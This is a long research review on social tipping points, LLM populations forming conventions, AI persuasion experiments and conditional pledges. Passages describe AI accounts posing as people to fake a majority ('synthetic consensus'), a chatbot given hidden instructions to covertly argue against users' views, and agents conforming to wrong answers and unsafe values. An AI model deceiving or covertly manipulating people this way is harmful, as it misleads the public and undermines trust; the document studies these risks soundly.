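For *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired the members of a group at random and showed everyone the same picture of a face, and each player typed a name for it. Partners who typed the same name each gained 10 cents, and those who typed different names each lost 10 cents. Players saw only what their partner had typed and did not know how large the group was. They earned nothing for agreeing as a group, but in every group nearly all the players soon settled on one name.

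At that point, players working for the researchers began to type a different name, such as "Mary", in every round. The others could not tell who these planted players were. Planted minorities of up to 21% failed, with an average of only 6% of the other players using the new name at the end. Minorities of 25% to 27% won over between 72% and 100% of the others, and a minority of 31% won over everyone. In one pair of groups, a single extra planted player made the difference between failure and success.

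A minority of 25% can win over the other 75% of a group because players who want to match a random partner have only their own recent experience to tell them which name most people use. In Centola and colleagues' model, each player types the name they have seen most often in the last *M* encounters. With *M* at about 12, the model correctly predicted 80% of the real players' choices.

Suppose 25% of the players are planted and always type "Mary". A player who remembers 12 encounters has about a 1.4% chance that at least seven of them were with planted players. A player who has met that many switches to "Mary", which makes the name slightly more common and further switches more likely. If only 20% are planted, the chance is about 0.4%, and the few players who switch usually meet the old name often enough to go back to it before anyone joins them.

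Long memories make these streaks rarer. In simulations of large populations, a minority must make up about 24% of the population if people remember 12 encounters, but about 40% if they remember 100. A custom that people have met every day since childhood may therefore be much harder to overturn than a name they agreed on a few minutes ago. In the model, a minority of less than 10% is enough if people value the new behaviour twice as much as the old one.

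Centola and colleagues warn that 25% "is not expected to be a universal value". Their players had no emotional attachment to the old name, a mismatch cost them only 10 cents, and the experiment had only ten groups. It is good evidence that tipping points exist among real people, but much weaker evidence of where they lie outside the game.

### When the old habit has become worse

Neither name in that game was better, whereas the habits that trouble reformers persist even though people would prefer something else. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, created this situation with 1,020 students in 54 small societies, most of them with 20 members. In each round, everyone met a random partner and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. Then, one by one at random moments,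 people began to earn more from green, until everyone did. Partners who chose different colours both paid a penalty, which was larger the more people in the society had chosen the other colour, so the first person to change paid the most.

Let *b* be the extra amount a person now earns from choosing green, *p* the largest possible penalty, and *x* the share of people who already choose green. Someone who chooses green has a 1 − *x* chance of meeting a partner who chose blue. If the penalty rises in proportion to the share of people on the other side, that meeting brings a penalty of *p*(1 − *x*), so the average loss from choosing green is *p*(1 − *x*)². The average loss from choosing blue is *px*². Green is the better choice when *b* is larger than the difference between these losses, *p*(1 − 2*x*), which happens once *x* passes the tipping point of 0.5 − 0.5*b*/*p*.

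The tipping point is 43% if the benefit of changing is 0.14 times the maximum penalty, 30% if the ratio is 0.40, and 23% if it is 0.54. Andreoni and his co-authors tested all three ratios and several other conditions.

| Condition | Tipping point | Societies that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Small benefit, large penalty | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
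| Members set the penalty | About 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Faster feedback | 43% | 1 of 6 |
| Fewer members | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for the first to change | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Opinion poll | 43% | 5 of 6 |

A tipping point matters only if enough people change before doing so benefits them. In the researchers' model, a person will go first only if they expect their example to bring the change forward for everyone by at least *p*/*b* − 1 rounds. That is about six rounds when the tipping point is 43% and one and a half when it is 30%. Based on the researchers' estimates of how these expectations varied, about 1% of people would be confident enough to go first when the tipping point is 43%, and about 55% when it is 30%. The model predicted that societies would change if their tipping point was below about 35%, and this was correct for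 23 of the 24 societies in the first four rows of the table.

In the societies that set their own penalties, members raised them over time, even though lowering them would have made the change easy. They apparently wanted to avoid the period of losses when some people choose blue and others green. People who had just lost a lot through a mismatch were especially likely to raise the penalty for everyone. People may do something similar when they criticise a neighbour for breaking a custom that they themselves would be glad to see end.

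Faster feedback discouraged people from choosing green, because anyone who did learned immediately that almost everyone else was still choosing blue. Information about preferences was much more useful. In one condition, the instructions described what most people in other societies had preferred at each stage. In another, members voted for the colour they preferred in round 14, when a clear majority could be expected to favour green. Everyone already knew how quickly preferences would shift, so they could have worked out most of this themselves. The poll probably helped because it made the majority's preference common knowledge. With only six societies per condition, however, the difference between five successes and four is not meaningful.

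Andreoni and colleagues also offered a reward to the four people who had chosen the winning colour for longest. This produced a group of early changers in all six societies, but the rest of the society followed in only three, perhaps because the reward gave the next most willing people no reason to join. Across all conditions, most early changers would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue throughout. They tended to tolerate risk and dislike conforming.

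In Centola's game neither name was better, so *b* is zero and the formula gives a tipping point of 50%, not 25%. The 50% is the share of players, including converts, at which a fully informed person would do better to switch. The 25% is the size of a core that never gives in, and that can recruit enough others to reach half when players happen to meet a run of people using its name. Such a core is hard to maintain if its members are people, who are penalised at every mismatch. A computer program loses nothing from a mismatch, which is one reason to ask whether machines could form the core.

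### Groups made up only of machines

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, can form conventions of their own. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had copies of a model play a version of the naming game, usually in groups of 24 with ten letters to choose from. Each copy received a record of its last five encounters but no information about the group. The researchers tested four models separately, and every group agreed on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the models.

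The groups favoured some letters over others, even when a single copy with no record of earlier encounters did not. With one model and the letters Q and M, this bias appeared by the third encounter. Copies that had failed to match with Q and then with M chose M next 55% of the time. Without a bias, copies that had failed with M and then with Q would have chosen Q equally often, but they did so only 15% of the time. Such differences added up until most groups settled on M.

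The share of copies needed to overturn a convention varied from 2% in one case, a single copy in a group of 48, to a 67% majority in another. The share depended on the model and on whether the group had settled on the letter it tended to favour. Groups of one model abandoned a disfavoured letter even when no opponents had been planted.

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) objected that the models may only have been repeating their training data. Researchers have published a great deal about such games, and most of the 14 models to which Barrie and Törnberg described the rules recognised a coordination game in which players should repeat a successful choice. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) pointed out that the models treated the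 game as one with a single partner. If each copy had stuck to its first successful letter, different pairs would have stuck to different letters and the group would never have agreed. Memorisation would also not explain why planted copies could overturn the group's choice.

The reply is convincing about how the groups reached agreement, but the objection still matters when language models are used as stand-ins for people. A group of models might tip at a particular point for the same reasons people do, because their training text describes people doing so, or for reasons peculiar to the model. Researchers need to know which explanation is right if they want to predict how a village will behave, but not if they only want to know how AI systems will behave towards one another.

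The number of machines also changes the outcome. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, recorded how four models respond to every possible history of recent encounters, then used these responses to simulate groups of many sizes choosing between two words. A single copy of one model preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more settled on "gay". With another model, the share of groups that settled on "African" rather than "White" rose from 63% to 100% as the groups grew.

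Above a certain size, a group that reached agreement always chose the same word. That size was two for one combination of model and words, and around 10,000 for another. NERDS (2026), a Copenhagen research group that took part in the work, notes that populations built from the same model can reach opposite outcomes just because one is larger. A company that tests one or twenty copies of its system may therefore learn little about the conventions that millions of copies would form.

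In all these groups, any copy could meet any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 AI agents on networks where each agent dealt only with its neighbours. On the most uneven network, a few agents had far more neighbours than the rest. To shift the consensus there, a committed minority typically had to make up 35% of the population if its members had the fewest neighbours, 16% if they were placed at random, and only 3% if they had the most.

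| Population | Committed minority needed | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of 20 to 30 people | Between 21% and 25% | Experiment with people |
| Model people who remember 100 encounters | About 40% | Simulation |
| Groups of 24 or 48 copies of one language model | 2% to 67% | Experiment with AI only |
| 10,000 AI agents on an uneven network | 3% to 35%, depending on position | Simulation based on AI responses |

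The language models in the table date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may well behave differently. But the range is so wide that a single figure such as 25% would be of little use for planning a change, even if the models were current.

### People and machines together

AI agents that join a human group may follow the majority rather than lead it. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, describes research in which agents adopted the majority view without being told to, and later work in which they conformed to wrong answers and unsafe values. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that the pull of the majority was at least as strong in groups of 500 agents as in groups of 20. Such agents therefore make poor committed minorities by default, and somebody would have to instruct them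 to hold out.

Easily led agents can still help a behaviour spread. Mingmin Feng, Eric Hitz and colleagues compared five language models with people in a study published in *npj Complexity* in November 2026. According to *Как ИИ-агенты могут влиять на распространение идей в социальных сетях* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Век, the researchers used the answers of 277 people who had judged energy policies and 284 who had considered moving to a new messaging app. Both tasks included information about what others were doing, such as how many of a person's acquaintances already used the app. Given similar tasks, the models generally needed fewer examples of other people's choices than the human participants did before making the same choice.

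The researchers then simulated how a behaviour would spread through 18 real friendship networks of American teenagers, replacing some of the teenagers with AI agents. The behaviour spread further when there were more agents, and even a fairly small share made a difference. Granovetter's crowd helps to explain why. In the square where the riot ended with one participant, adding one person with a threshold of 1 would eventually have brought in everyone else. But this part of the study was a simulation, so it did not test how real teenagers would respond to AI agents.

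*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which real people interacted with AI agents. Groups of 24 played 40 rounds of a game. In each round, randomly paired partners described the same abstract shape and then saw each other's description. The researchers varied the number of AI agents, apparently with one group for each number, and measured how similar the descriptions had become by the end.

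| AI agents among the 24 | Agreement compared with the all-human group |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8% higher |
| 8 | 23% lower |
| 12 | 14.5% lower |
| 18 | About 4% higher |

Three agents seemed to adapt to the people and help them agree. With eight or twelve agents, neither side adapted fully to the other. With eighteen, the six people adopted the agents' way of describing things. The mostly human group described the shape as a sitting rabbit, while the group made up mostly of agents listed triangles and squares. People in groups with more agents were also less satisfied with the description their group reached.

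The eight agents made up a third of their group, but about 61% of the words the group settled on came mainly from them. They were not told to promote a particular description. They influenced the result because copies of one model start out with similar wording and stick to it more consistently than people do. Such a bloc can form without anyone planning it, wherever many people use assistants from the same company.

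In another version, the researchers told the eight agents to hold more firmly to their own wording. This made them more like a committed minority, and at 33% of the group they were well above Centola's 25%. They gained more influence over the ideas in the final descriptions, but the group agreed even less than before. This is a reason not to assume that a committed quarter will always shift a group, although the two games are not closely comparable. Chen's players could describe the shape in countless ways and had no established convention to overturn, and the agents resisted changing their wording but could still be swayed.

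### One system with many accounts

Machines could certainly have replaced the planted players in Centola's experiment. Those players only typed one name repeatedly, which a few lines of code could do, and a partner who failed to match a machine would have lost the same 10 cents. When people need to match a machine, it counts as much as a person. If AI agents placed a quarter of a small company's orders and all wrote dates in the same format, the company would have good reason to adopt that format, even if it knew those customers were machines.

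Most entrenched habits depend on what other people do. Suppose the team of ten colleagues added five AI agents that never answered messages at night. If the humans kept settling questions in the evening, a colleague who stopped answering at night would still miss the discussion. The agents, however many there were, would not count towards the seven people who need to stop before stopping becomes worthwhile.

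In such cases, one system speaking through many accounts could act as a committed minority only if people mistook the accounts for other people. Computer scientists have warned about this. In UBC's *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026), the researcher Daniel Thilo Schroeder calls the danger "synthetic consensus", the illusion that everyone agrees. Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeated a script, but AI accounts can hold different conversations and adjust their messages according to what works.

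An operator would need one account for every three real members to make up a quarter of an online community, or 10,000 accounts alongside 30,000 real members. But the number of accounts matters less than how often people meet them. A few very active accounts might supply a quarter of what members read, and Passaro's simulations suggest that fewer accounts could be enough if they were well connected. However, an account usually becomes well connected because many real people choose to follow it, which takes time and may attract scrutiny.

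A patient operator might need a smaller committed minority. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, simulated committed minorities whose members moved from one neighbourhood to the next. In many versions the whole population eventually adopted the new convention, and movement sped this up more than anything else. Software can run for years and join one online community after another. But the simulated agents only copied whatever they saw most often around them, whereas real people might become suspicious if the same newcomers kept promoting the same opinion.

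Repetition can also put people off. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024), 94 people discussed two social issues with one, three or five AI agents. The arguments were the same regardless of the number of agents. Several agents changed people's opinions more than one did, but five had no more effect than three, and more of the people who faced five rejected the arguments and moved further from the agents' position. The experiment measured opinions after a conversation, not changes in custom.

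If a false minority did succeed, whether the change lasted would depend on why the old habit had persisted. A new convention can outlive the accounts that started it once real people are matching one another, but if the operator removes the accounts before about half of the real members have switched, most converts will probably go back. In a collective action problem, the deception would not work for long even if nobody discovered it, because people who believe everyone else is contributing still gain by holding back. With honour killing, a family that trusted an imaginary majority could lose its standing among its actual neighbours. The operator would have exposed the family to that risk without its knowledge.

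People who profit from a bad habit can use the same method to protect it, and they may have more money to spend than those who want change. Centola and colleagues mention research on the Chinese government's use of anonymous commentators, who steer online discussion towards national pride and away from shared grievances. If supporters of the old and the new behaviour both ran thousands of accounts, the side with more money might win, regardless of what most people wanted.

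### Disclosure, detection and trust

One possible safeguard is to require AI accounts to identify themselves. After the game, Chen's players reviewed some of their exchanges, guessed whether each partner had been human, and rated how willing they were to adopt the partner's wording. They were about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, if they thought the partner was an AI. Chen and colleagues argue that this reluctance is useful and that hiding an agent's identity removes it. The reluctance seemed to disappear in the group with eighteen agents, but that group included only six people.

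AI labels may have less effect when people see only a group's combined behaviour. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) describes an experiment in which players learned their group's combined result but not what each member had contributed. How much they cooperated depended on how the group behaved, not on whether one member was labelled as an AI. A counter showing that 10,000 accounts support a proposal could similarly influence people, even if each account's profile labelled it as a machine. For disclosure to work there, the counter would have to exclude the machines.

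Labels also depend on honest operators, so platforms would need to detect the dishonest ones. Luca Luceri of the University of Southern California says in USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) that even simple AI agents can coordinate and amplify one another without human control, and that such campaigns could become much harder to detect. If platforms can no longer identify these accounts by what they write, they may have to check who is behind them. Ordinary users would then lose some of their anonymity, which people who secretly oppose a norm have particular reason to value.

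Merely suspecting that some participants in an online discussion are machines can stop people from changing their behaviour, even if every participant is human. Suppose half of the participants say they are ready to give up a custom. A reader who takes all the participants for real people will put support at 50%. A reader who suspects that 30% of the participants are machines, all in favour, will put it at 20 out of every 70 real people, or about 29%. Someone with a threshold of 40% would act in the first case but not in the second.

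Covert accounts could make it harder for real minorities to show how large they are, and prolong pluralistic ignorance. The poll in Andreoni's experiment helped five of six societies because every vote came from a member who would have to live with the result. People could not be sure of that in an online poll where machines could vote unnoticed.

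## Does persuading individuals change what a group does?

An AI system can also try to change people's behaviour without false accounts, by arguing its case in millions of separate conversations. Recent experiments show that AI argues more persuasively in writing than highly skilled people do. But many entrenched habits persist among people who already dislike them, so a better argument against the habit may not help these people change.

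### Better than debate champions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

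The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, spent about eight hours on paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them tried again after spending about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement compared with the control group |
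|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The AI's advantage probably came from the amount of information it supplied. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims moved opinions further, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. An AI that uses only honest methods could therefore lose an argument to one that makes things up.

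Hackenburg and colleagues also measured behaviour. An AI and 18 canvassers asked people to give Save the Children some of a £1 bonus. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers questioned people again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, participants received another £1 bonus, and those who had talked to the AI did not donate detectably more of it than the control group.

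### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In those experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a chosen topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot can persuade people who are using it for their own purposes. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters, who spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. It did so only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. A second group used an ordinary chatbot and then, during the final survey, had one conversation in which an AI argued openly against their view. A third group used only the ordinary chatbot.

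The eight weeks of hidden argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the hidden argument had a small effect, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's. Velez and colleagues measured opinions, not political behaviour. They dropped a follow-up survey planned for four weeks later because the first effect was too small, so it is unclear how long either effect lasted.

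The chatbot had few chances to argue. It mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and the subject never came up for 40% of the people in its group, although the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. Even among people who did encounter the argument, the estimated effect was about a fifth of that of the open conversation. A passing remark is probably less persuasive than a discussion, and a hidden attempt typically contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

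Users with the hidden persuader were also somewhat more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder would probably have more effect, but it would also lose more users and be easier to catch. These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to manipulate the public secretly, but less so for the LessWrong commenter's high-integrity methods, since the AI that argued openly was much more persuasive. The main difficulty with an open approach would be getting people to start the conversation.

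### Changing opinions and changing expectations

Even a very persuasive conversation may not change what a group does if it changes people's beliefs about the value of stopping rather than about whether others will stop. The ten colleagues who answer messages at night would already prefer to stop together. Suppose an AI convinces each of them that free evenings are worth even more than they thought, which raises the value of stopping together from 5 to 6. To stop, a colleague would then have to think each of the others about 65% likely to do the same, compared with 68% before. A colleague who puts that chance at 50% will keep answering.

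Now suppose the AI instead gives everyone good evidence that each colleague is 80% likely to stop, without changing their opinion of free evenings. The chance that at least seven of the other nine will stop is then about 74%, above the 40% needed to make stopping worthwhile. All ten stop, even though they want the same things as before.

For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott invited 500 young married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, to sessions of 30 men from the same area. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. When the researchers paid the men to guess how many others in their session had agreed, about three quarters guessed too low. This pluralistic ignorance existed even among acquaintances, since the average man knew 15 of the 29 others. In another survey, men who rarely discussed the subject with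 friends and relatives misjudged other men's views much more than those who often did.

The researchers then told half of the men the true figure for their session. Every man chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who weren't told the figure, 23% chose the service, and the share was 9 percentage points higher among those who were. The whole increase came from men who had underestimated the others' support. Three to five months later, the wives of men who had learned the figure were more likely to have applied for a job outside the home (about 16% compared with 6%) and to have had an interview (about 6% compared with 1%). The study was too small to tell whether more of them had found work.

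Bursztyn and colleagues also worked with a company that offered about 300 women a choice between telephone interviewing from home and better-paid interviewing in shopping malls. Only 18% of the women who weren't told what men thought chose the malls. Among those first told that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home, 33% chose the malls, and more of them turned up for the job. Accurately reporting what men already thought was enough to change women's choices, without any argument that women should work.

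Such a report can mislead if it covers only the most popular question. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students at a university in Riyadh, also found that people underestimated support for women working, but the pattern was markedly different for questions about how a mother's job affects her family. An AI that published only the first result might encourage a woman to take a job without preparing her for objections at home.

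A radio experiment in Rwanda suggests that a story can also change expectations. Paluck (2009), in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, studied 480 people in twelve communities about ten years after the genocide. For a year, half the communities listened together to a soap opera about two villages in conflict, in which some characters made friends across the divide and spoke out against leaders who wanted violence. The other communities listened to one about health.

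The reconciliation programme did not persuade its listeners of its messages about the causes of violence. They were also slightly less likely than the comparison group to believe its message that people can recover from trauma. But they were more likely to say that people should speak up when they disagree, and less likely to say they would tell their children to marry within their own group. For someone who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of saying this about marriage, the chance fell to about 40%.

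The programme also seemed to affect what people did. At a farewell party, each community received a stereo and a set of tapes, and had to decide who would look after them. Researchers quietly wrote down the discussion. In the six communities that had heard about health, somebody usually suggested giving the stereo to the local authority and the others agreed. Those six discussions included one dissenting opinion in total, compared with seven in the six communities that had heard about reconciliation.

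Paluck concludes that it may be more useful to target social norms than personal beliefs. Her experiment supports this only moderately, because some of her questions about norms could also measure personal opinion. A father who says he would let his daughter marry outside the group may be describing his own view rather than what he expects of his neighbours. Answers to the one question directly about the community, whether there was mistrust in it, showed no change. The Saudi experiment separates norms from personal beliefs more cleanly, because the researchers told the men only what other men thought.

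Listening together may have helped the Rwandan programme. Paluck points out that people who hear a programme in a group also learn that others have heard it, and can see how they react. This would bring the ideas closer to common knowledge. Both soap operas had group audiences, so the experiment did not test how much this contributed. A chatbot that persuades each villager in private would lose any such advantage, so an AI system might have more effect by writing a soap opera for people to hear together.

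### From a conversation to an institution

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose Fukuyama's city has a million adults and will vote on its new water pipes. An AI offers each of them an open conversation that raises support by 21 percentage points among those who take part. If 2% take part, 4,200 of those 20,000 people become supporters, and support across the city rises by 0.42 points. If the vote is ten months later and the effect fades as it did in the debating experiments, about 620 of the new supporters remain, and the citywide gain shrinks to 0.06 points.

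| Share of adults who take part | Gain in support at once | Gain after ten months |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 points | 0.06 points |
| 24% | 5 points | 0.7 points |
| 100% | 21 points | 3 points |

A campaign that needed 5 points would therefore have to reach about a quarter of the city just before the vote. If the conversations took place ten months earlier, even one with every adult would not be enough. People could talk to the AI more than once, but nobody has yet shown whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

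Reaching even 2% may be difficult. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million voters, and fewer than one in a thousand enrolled, even though the study paid participants. The study asked for months of regular use, so a request for a single conversation might attract many more people. Popular chatbots have huge audiences, but people seldom use them to talk about politics. In one week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting. The people who do raise politics are also likely to be the most interested in it, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

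Chen, Kalla and colleagues separate receiving a message from accepting it in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025). Most experiments pay people to attend to the message, so they measure only acceptance. David Rand, a researcher whose work appears in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), calls getting people to engage with a bot at all a high bar. People may also object to being approached by a machine. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) that studies of forced exposure do not address whether people regard such outreach as legitimate.

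Fading opinions matter more for some problems than for others. A short campaign just before an agreed date might be enough to fix a coordination failure, because the new convention then sustains itself, but a few weeks of enthusiasm would achieve little in a collective action problem without penalties. Velez and colleagues looked at a shorter period. They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that praised it, and about 60% of the effect on their opinions remained three weeks later.

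An AI may also be better at weakening old convictions than at creating new ones. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI made people less confident of their political views for up to 21 days, but that attempts to make them more confident failed. Doubt about an old custom may help a reformer, but it probably isn't enough for someone who has to abandon the custom first, while the neighbours still disapprove.

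In the experiments, usually only one side argued, whereas in the city the water sellers could use AI too. If both sides were equally persuasive and reached the same people, the net effect might be close to zero. A side without AI would be at a disadvantage, since Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Hackenburg and colleagues add that where both sides have the best systems, power may pass to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, also warns of an arms race in which each side finds, misrepresents or invents facts to support its view. After hearing two long, confident arguments, residents might reasonably decide to leave the pipes as they are.

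Persuasion changes what a group does only if the people persuaded also act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. But the kinds of conversation that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. For example, giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get them to sign.

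The two effects also occurred in different people. Opinions changed mostly among those who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who already had. This is encouraging for coordination failures, where most people are already sympathetic and only need to act. However, someone who signs a petition loses nothing if nobody else signs, whereas a colleague who is the only one to stop answering messages is worse off.

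Changing political opinions may also have little effect on how people treat one another. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that AI messages made some people's views more moderate, but had weaker and inconsistent effects on their willingness to treat political opponents fairly. Similarly, someone who changes their mind about a custom might still be just as ready to punish a neighbour who breaks it.

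Finally, persuaded people go home to others who have not changed. *Effects of Friendship Influence and Normative Pressure on Adolescent Attitudes and Behaviors* warns that a school programme can change a pupil whose friends then change him back. In the illustration, the 4,200 new supporters are scattered through a city of a million. Someone with 50 randomly chosen acquaintances would have about an 81% chance of knowing none of them. This doesn't matter for a secret ballot, but someone waiting for others to drop a custom would probably see no sign of change. It might be better to hold all 20,000 conversations in one district, where people could see their neighbours change.

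### Persuading a few people in the right places

Someone who expects a lot from persuasive AI can reply that it need not persuade the whole city. It could focus on people whose behaviour many others notice, or on those with the power to decide. In the simulations of AI agents on an uneven network, a small minority was enough if its members had the most neighbours.

The best-known evidence about real people comes from an experiment by Paluck, Hana Shepherd and Peter Aronow in 56 American schools with 24,191 pupils. Blattman (2016) reprints the abstract in *An anti-bullying program that works big time*. The researchers mapped each school's social network by asking pupils whom they spent time with. In a random half of the schools, they encouraged a random group of 20 to 32 pupils to take a public stand against conflict. These pupils chose which problems to address, put up posters pairing slogans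 with their own photographs, and gave other pupils orange wristbands for friendly acts.

The programme worked better in groups with more "social referents", the pupils who attract the most attention from others. The number in each group was random, so this comparison is more convincing than one between schools that chose their own leaders. According to the network analysis, social referents also spread the impression that conflict was less normal. Paluck explained that pupils work out their school's norms "by observing what other students think and do" (quoted in CNN, 2016).

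The original paper stated that disciplinary reports of conflict fell by 30%. In a *Correction* (2018), Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow reduced this to 25% and noted that the overall effect was not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore better evidence that it matters who leads such a campaign than that the average campaign works.

Attempts to repeat the programme elsewhere have had mixed results. Bowes, Aryani and colleagues (2019), in *The development and pilot testing of an adolescent bullying intervention in Indonesia*, adapted it and chose most of its leaders by counting how often other pupils named them. Bullying fell in a first, non-randomised trial in South Sulawesi. In a randomised trial of eight schools in Central Java, bullying rose both in schools with the programme and in those without it. The Indonesian version also trained teachers, so even a clear success would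 not have shown how much the well-connected pupils contributed.

Well-connected people can sometimes be found without mapping the whole network. *Exploiting social influence to magnify population-level behaviour change*, the plan for a health trial in Honduras, cites earlier work there suggesting that it may be better to approach the friends of randomly chosen people than those people themselves. This is probably because someone with many friends is more likely to be named as a friend. An AI with access to everyone's messages could identify well-connected people more precisely, but many people would object to it reading their messages.

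There is much less evidence about persuading people in power. The studies of leaders' deaths suggest that changing an autocrat's mind could greatly affect economic policy, but the people in the AI experiments were mostly paid survey participants and ordinary voters. A minister has advisers who can check an AI's claims, and may have interests that no argument will change.

Influential people can also lose their influence if others think they are passing on someone else's message. Paluck told CNN that the researchers wanted the message to come from the pupils themselves. An AI that found the most respected pupils and gave each a persuasive speech might well get worse results than one that helped them design their own posters.

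## Can AI help a group agree on a change and trust each other to make it?

People who have changed their minds about a habit still have to agree on what to do instead, and each has to believe that the others will do it. An AI system could help by hearing each side in private and mediating between them, by collecting promises that take effect only if enough people join, or by bargaining on behalf of its user.

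### A mediator that keeps secrets

Suppose the ten colleagues would pay up to 30 in all to end the late messages, and the manager would accept 20. A price of 25 would suit both sides. But like the two AI laboratories that might both accept a pause, neither side wants to reveal its limit first. A mediator could take both figures in private and announce either a price or that there is no deal. If the talks fail, neither side learns how close they came. If the mediator is a program, some processors can run it in a sealed area that even the computer's owner cannot read, and can prove to both sides which program is running, although researchers have broken into several such designs.

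People can still lie to a mediator who keeps their answers secret. Suppose a manager would accept 20 and the colleagues would pay 30. If the mediator always splits the difference, the manager can ask for 28 and get 29 instead of 25. The colleagues can likewise say that they would pay no more than 22. If both sides exaggerate like this, the mediator finds no deal, although one exists. The mediator could instead fix a price of 25 in advance and ask each side for a yes or no. Neither side could then gain by lying, but a manager who needed 27 would refuse, even though the colleagues would have paid 30. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when neither side can be sure a deal exists and no outsider adds money, no rule secures every worthwhile deal. A more intelligent mediator can find a better rule, but under those conditions it would still miss some worthwhile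 deals.

### Promises that bind only if enough people join

The pledge against footbinding was worth signing only once enough families had joined. A conditional commitment avoids this problem because it binds nobody until enough people have signed. The ten colleagues' pledge, for example, binds nobody until eight of them have signed.

If five signatures were enough, five people might have to stop while the others carried on, and each of the five would get 0. A minimum of ten prevents this, but one refusal would then block the agreement.

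| Chance that each colleague signs | Chance of at least eight signatures | Chance of all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 38% | 3% |
| 80% | 68% | 11% |
| 90% | 93% | 35% |

The organiser can try again after a pledge fails, as long as signing it did nobody any harm. If a paper pledge needs eight signatures and gets only seven, the boss can identify those seven people as troublemakers. Software that reveals the names only when the eighth person signs would remove this risk. Such software needs very little intelligence, though a capable AI could help a group work out the right minimum number of signatures and the wording of the pledge.

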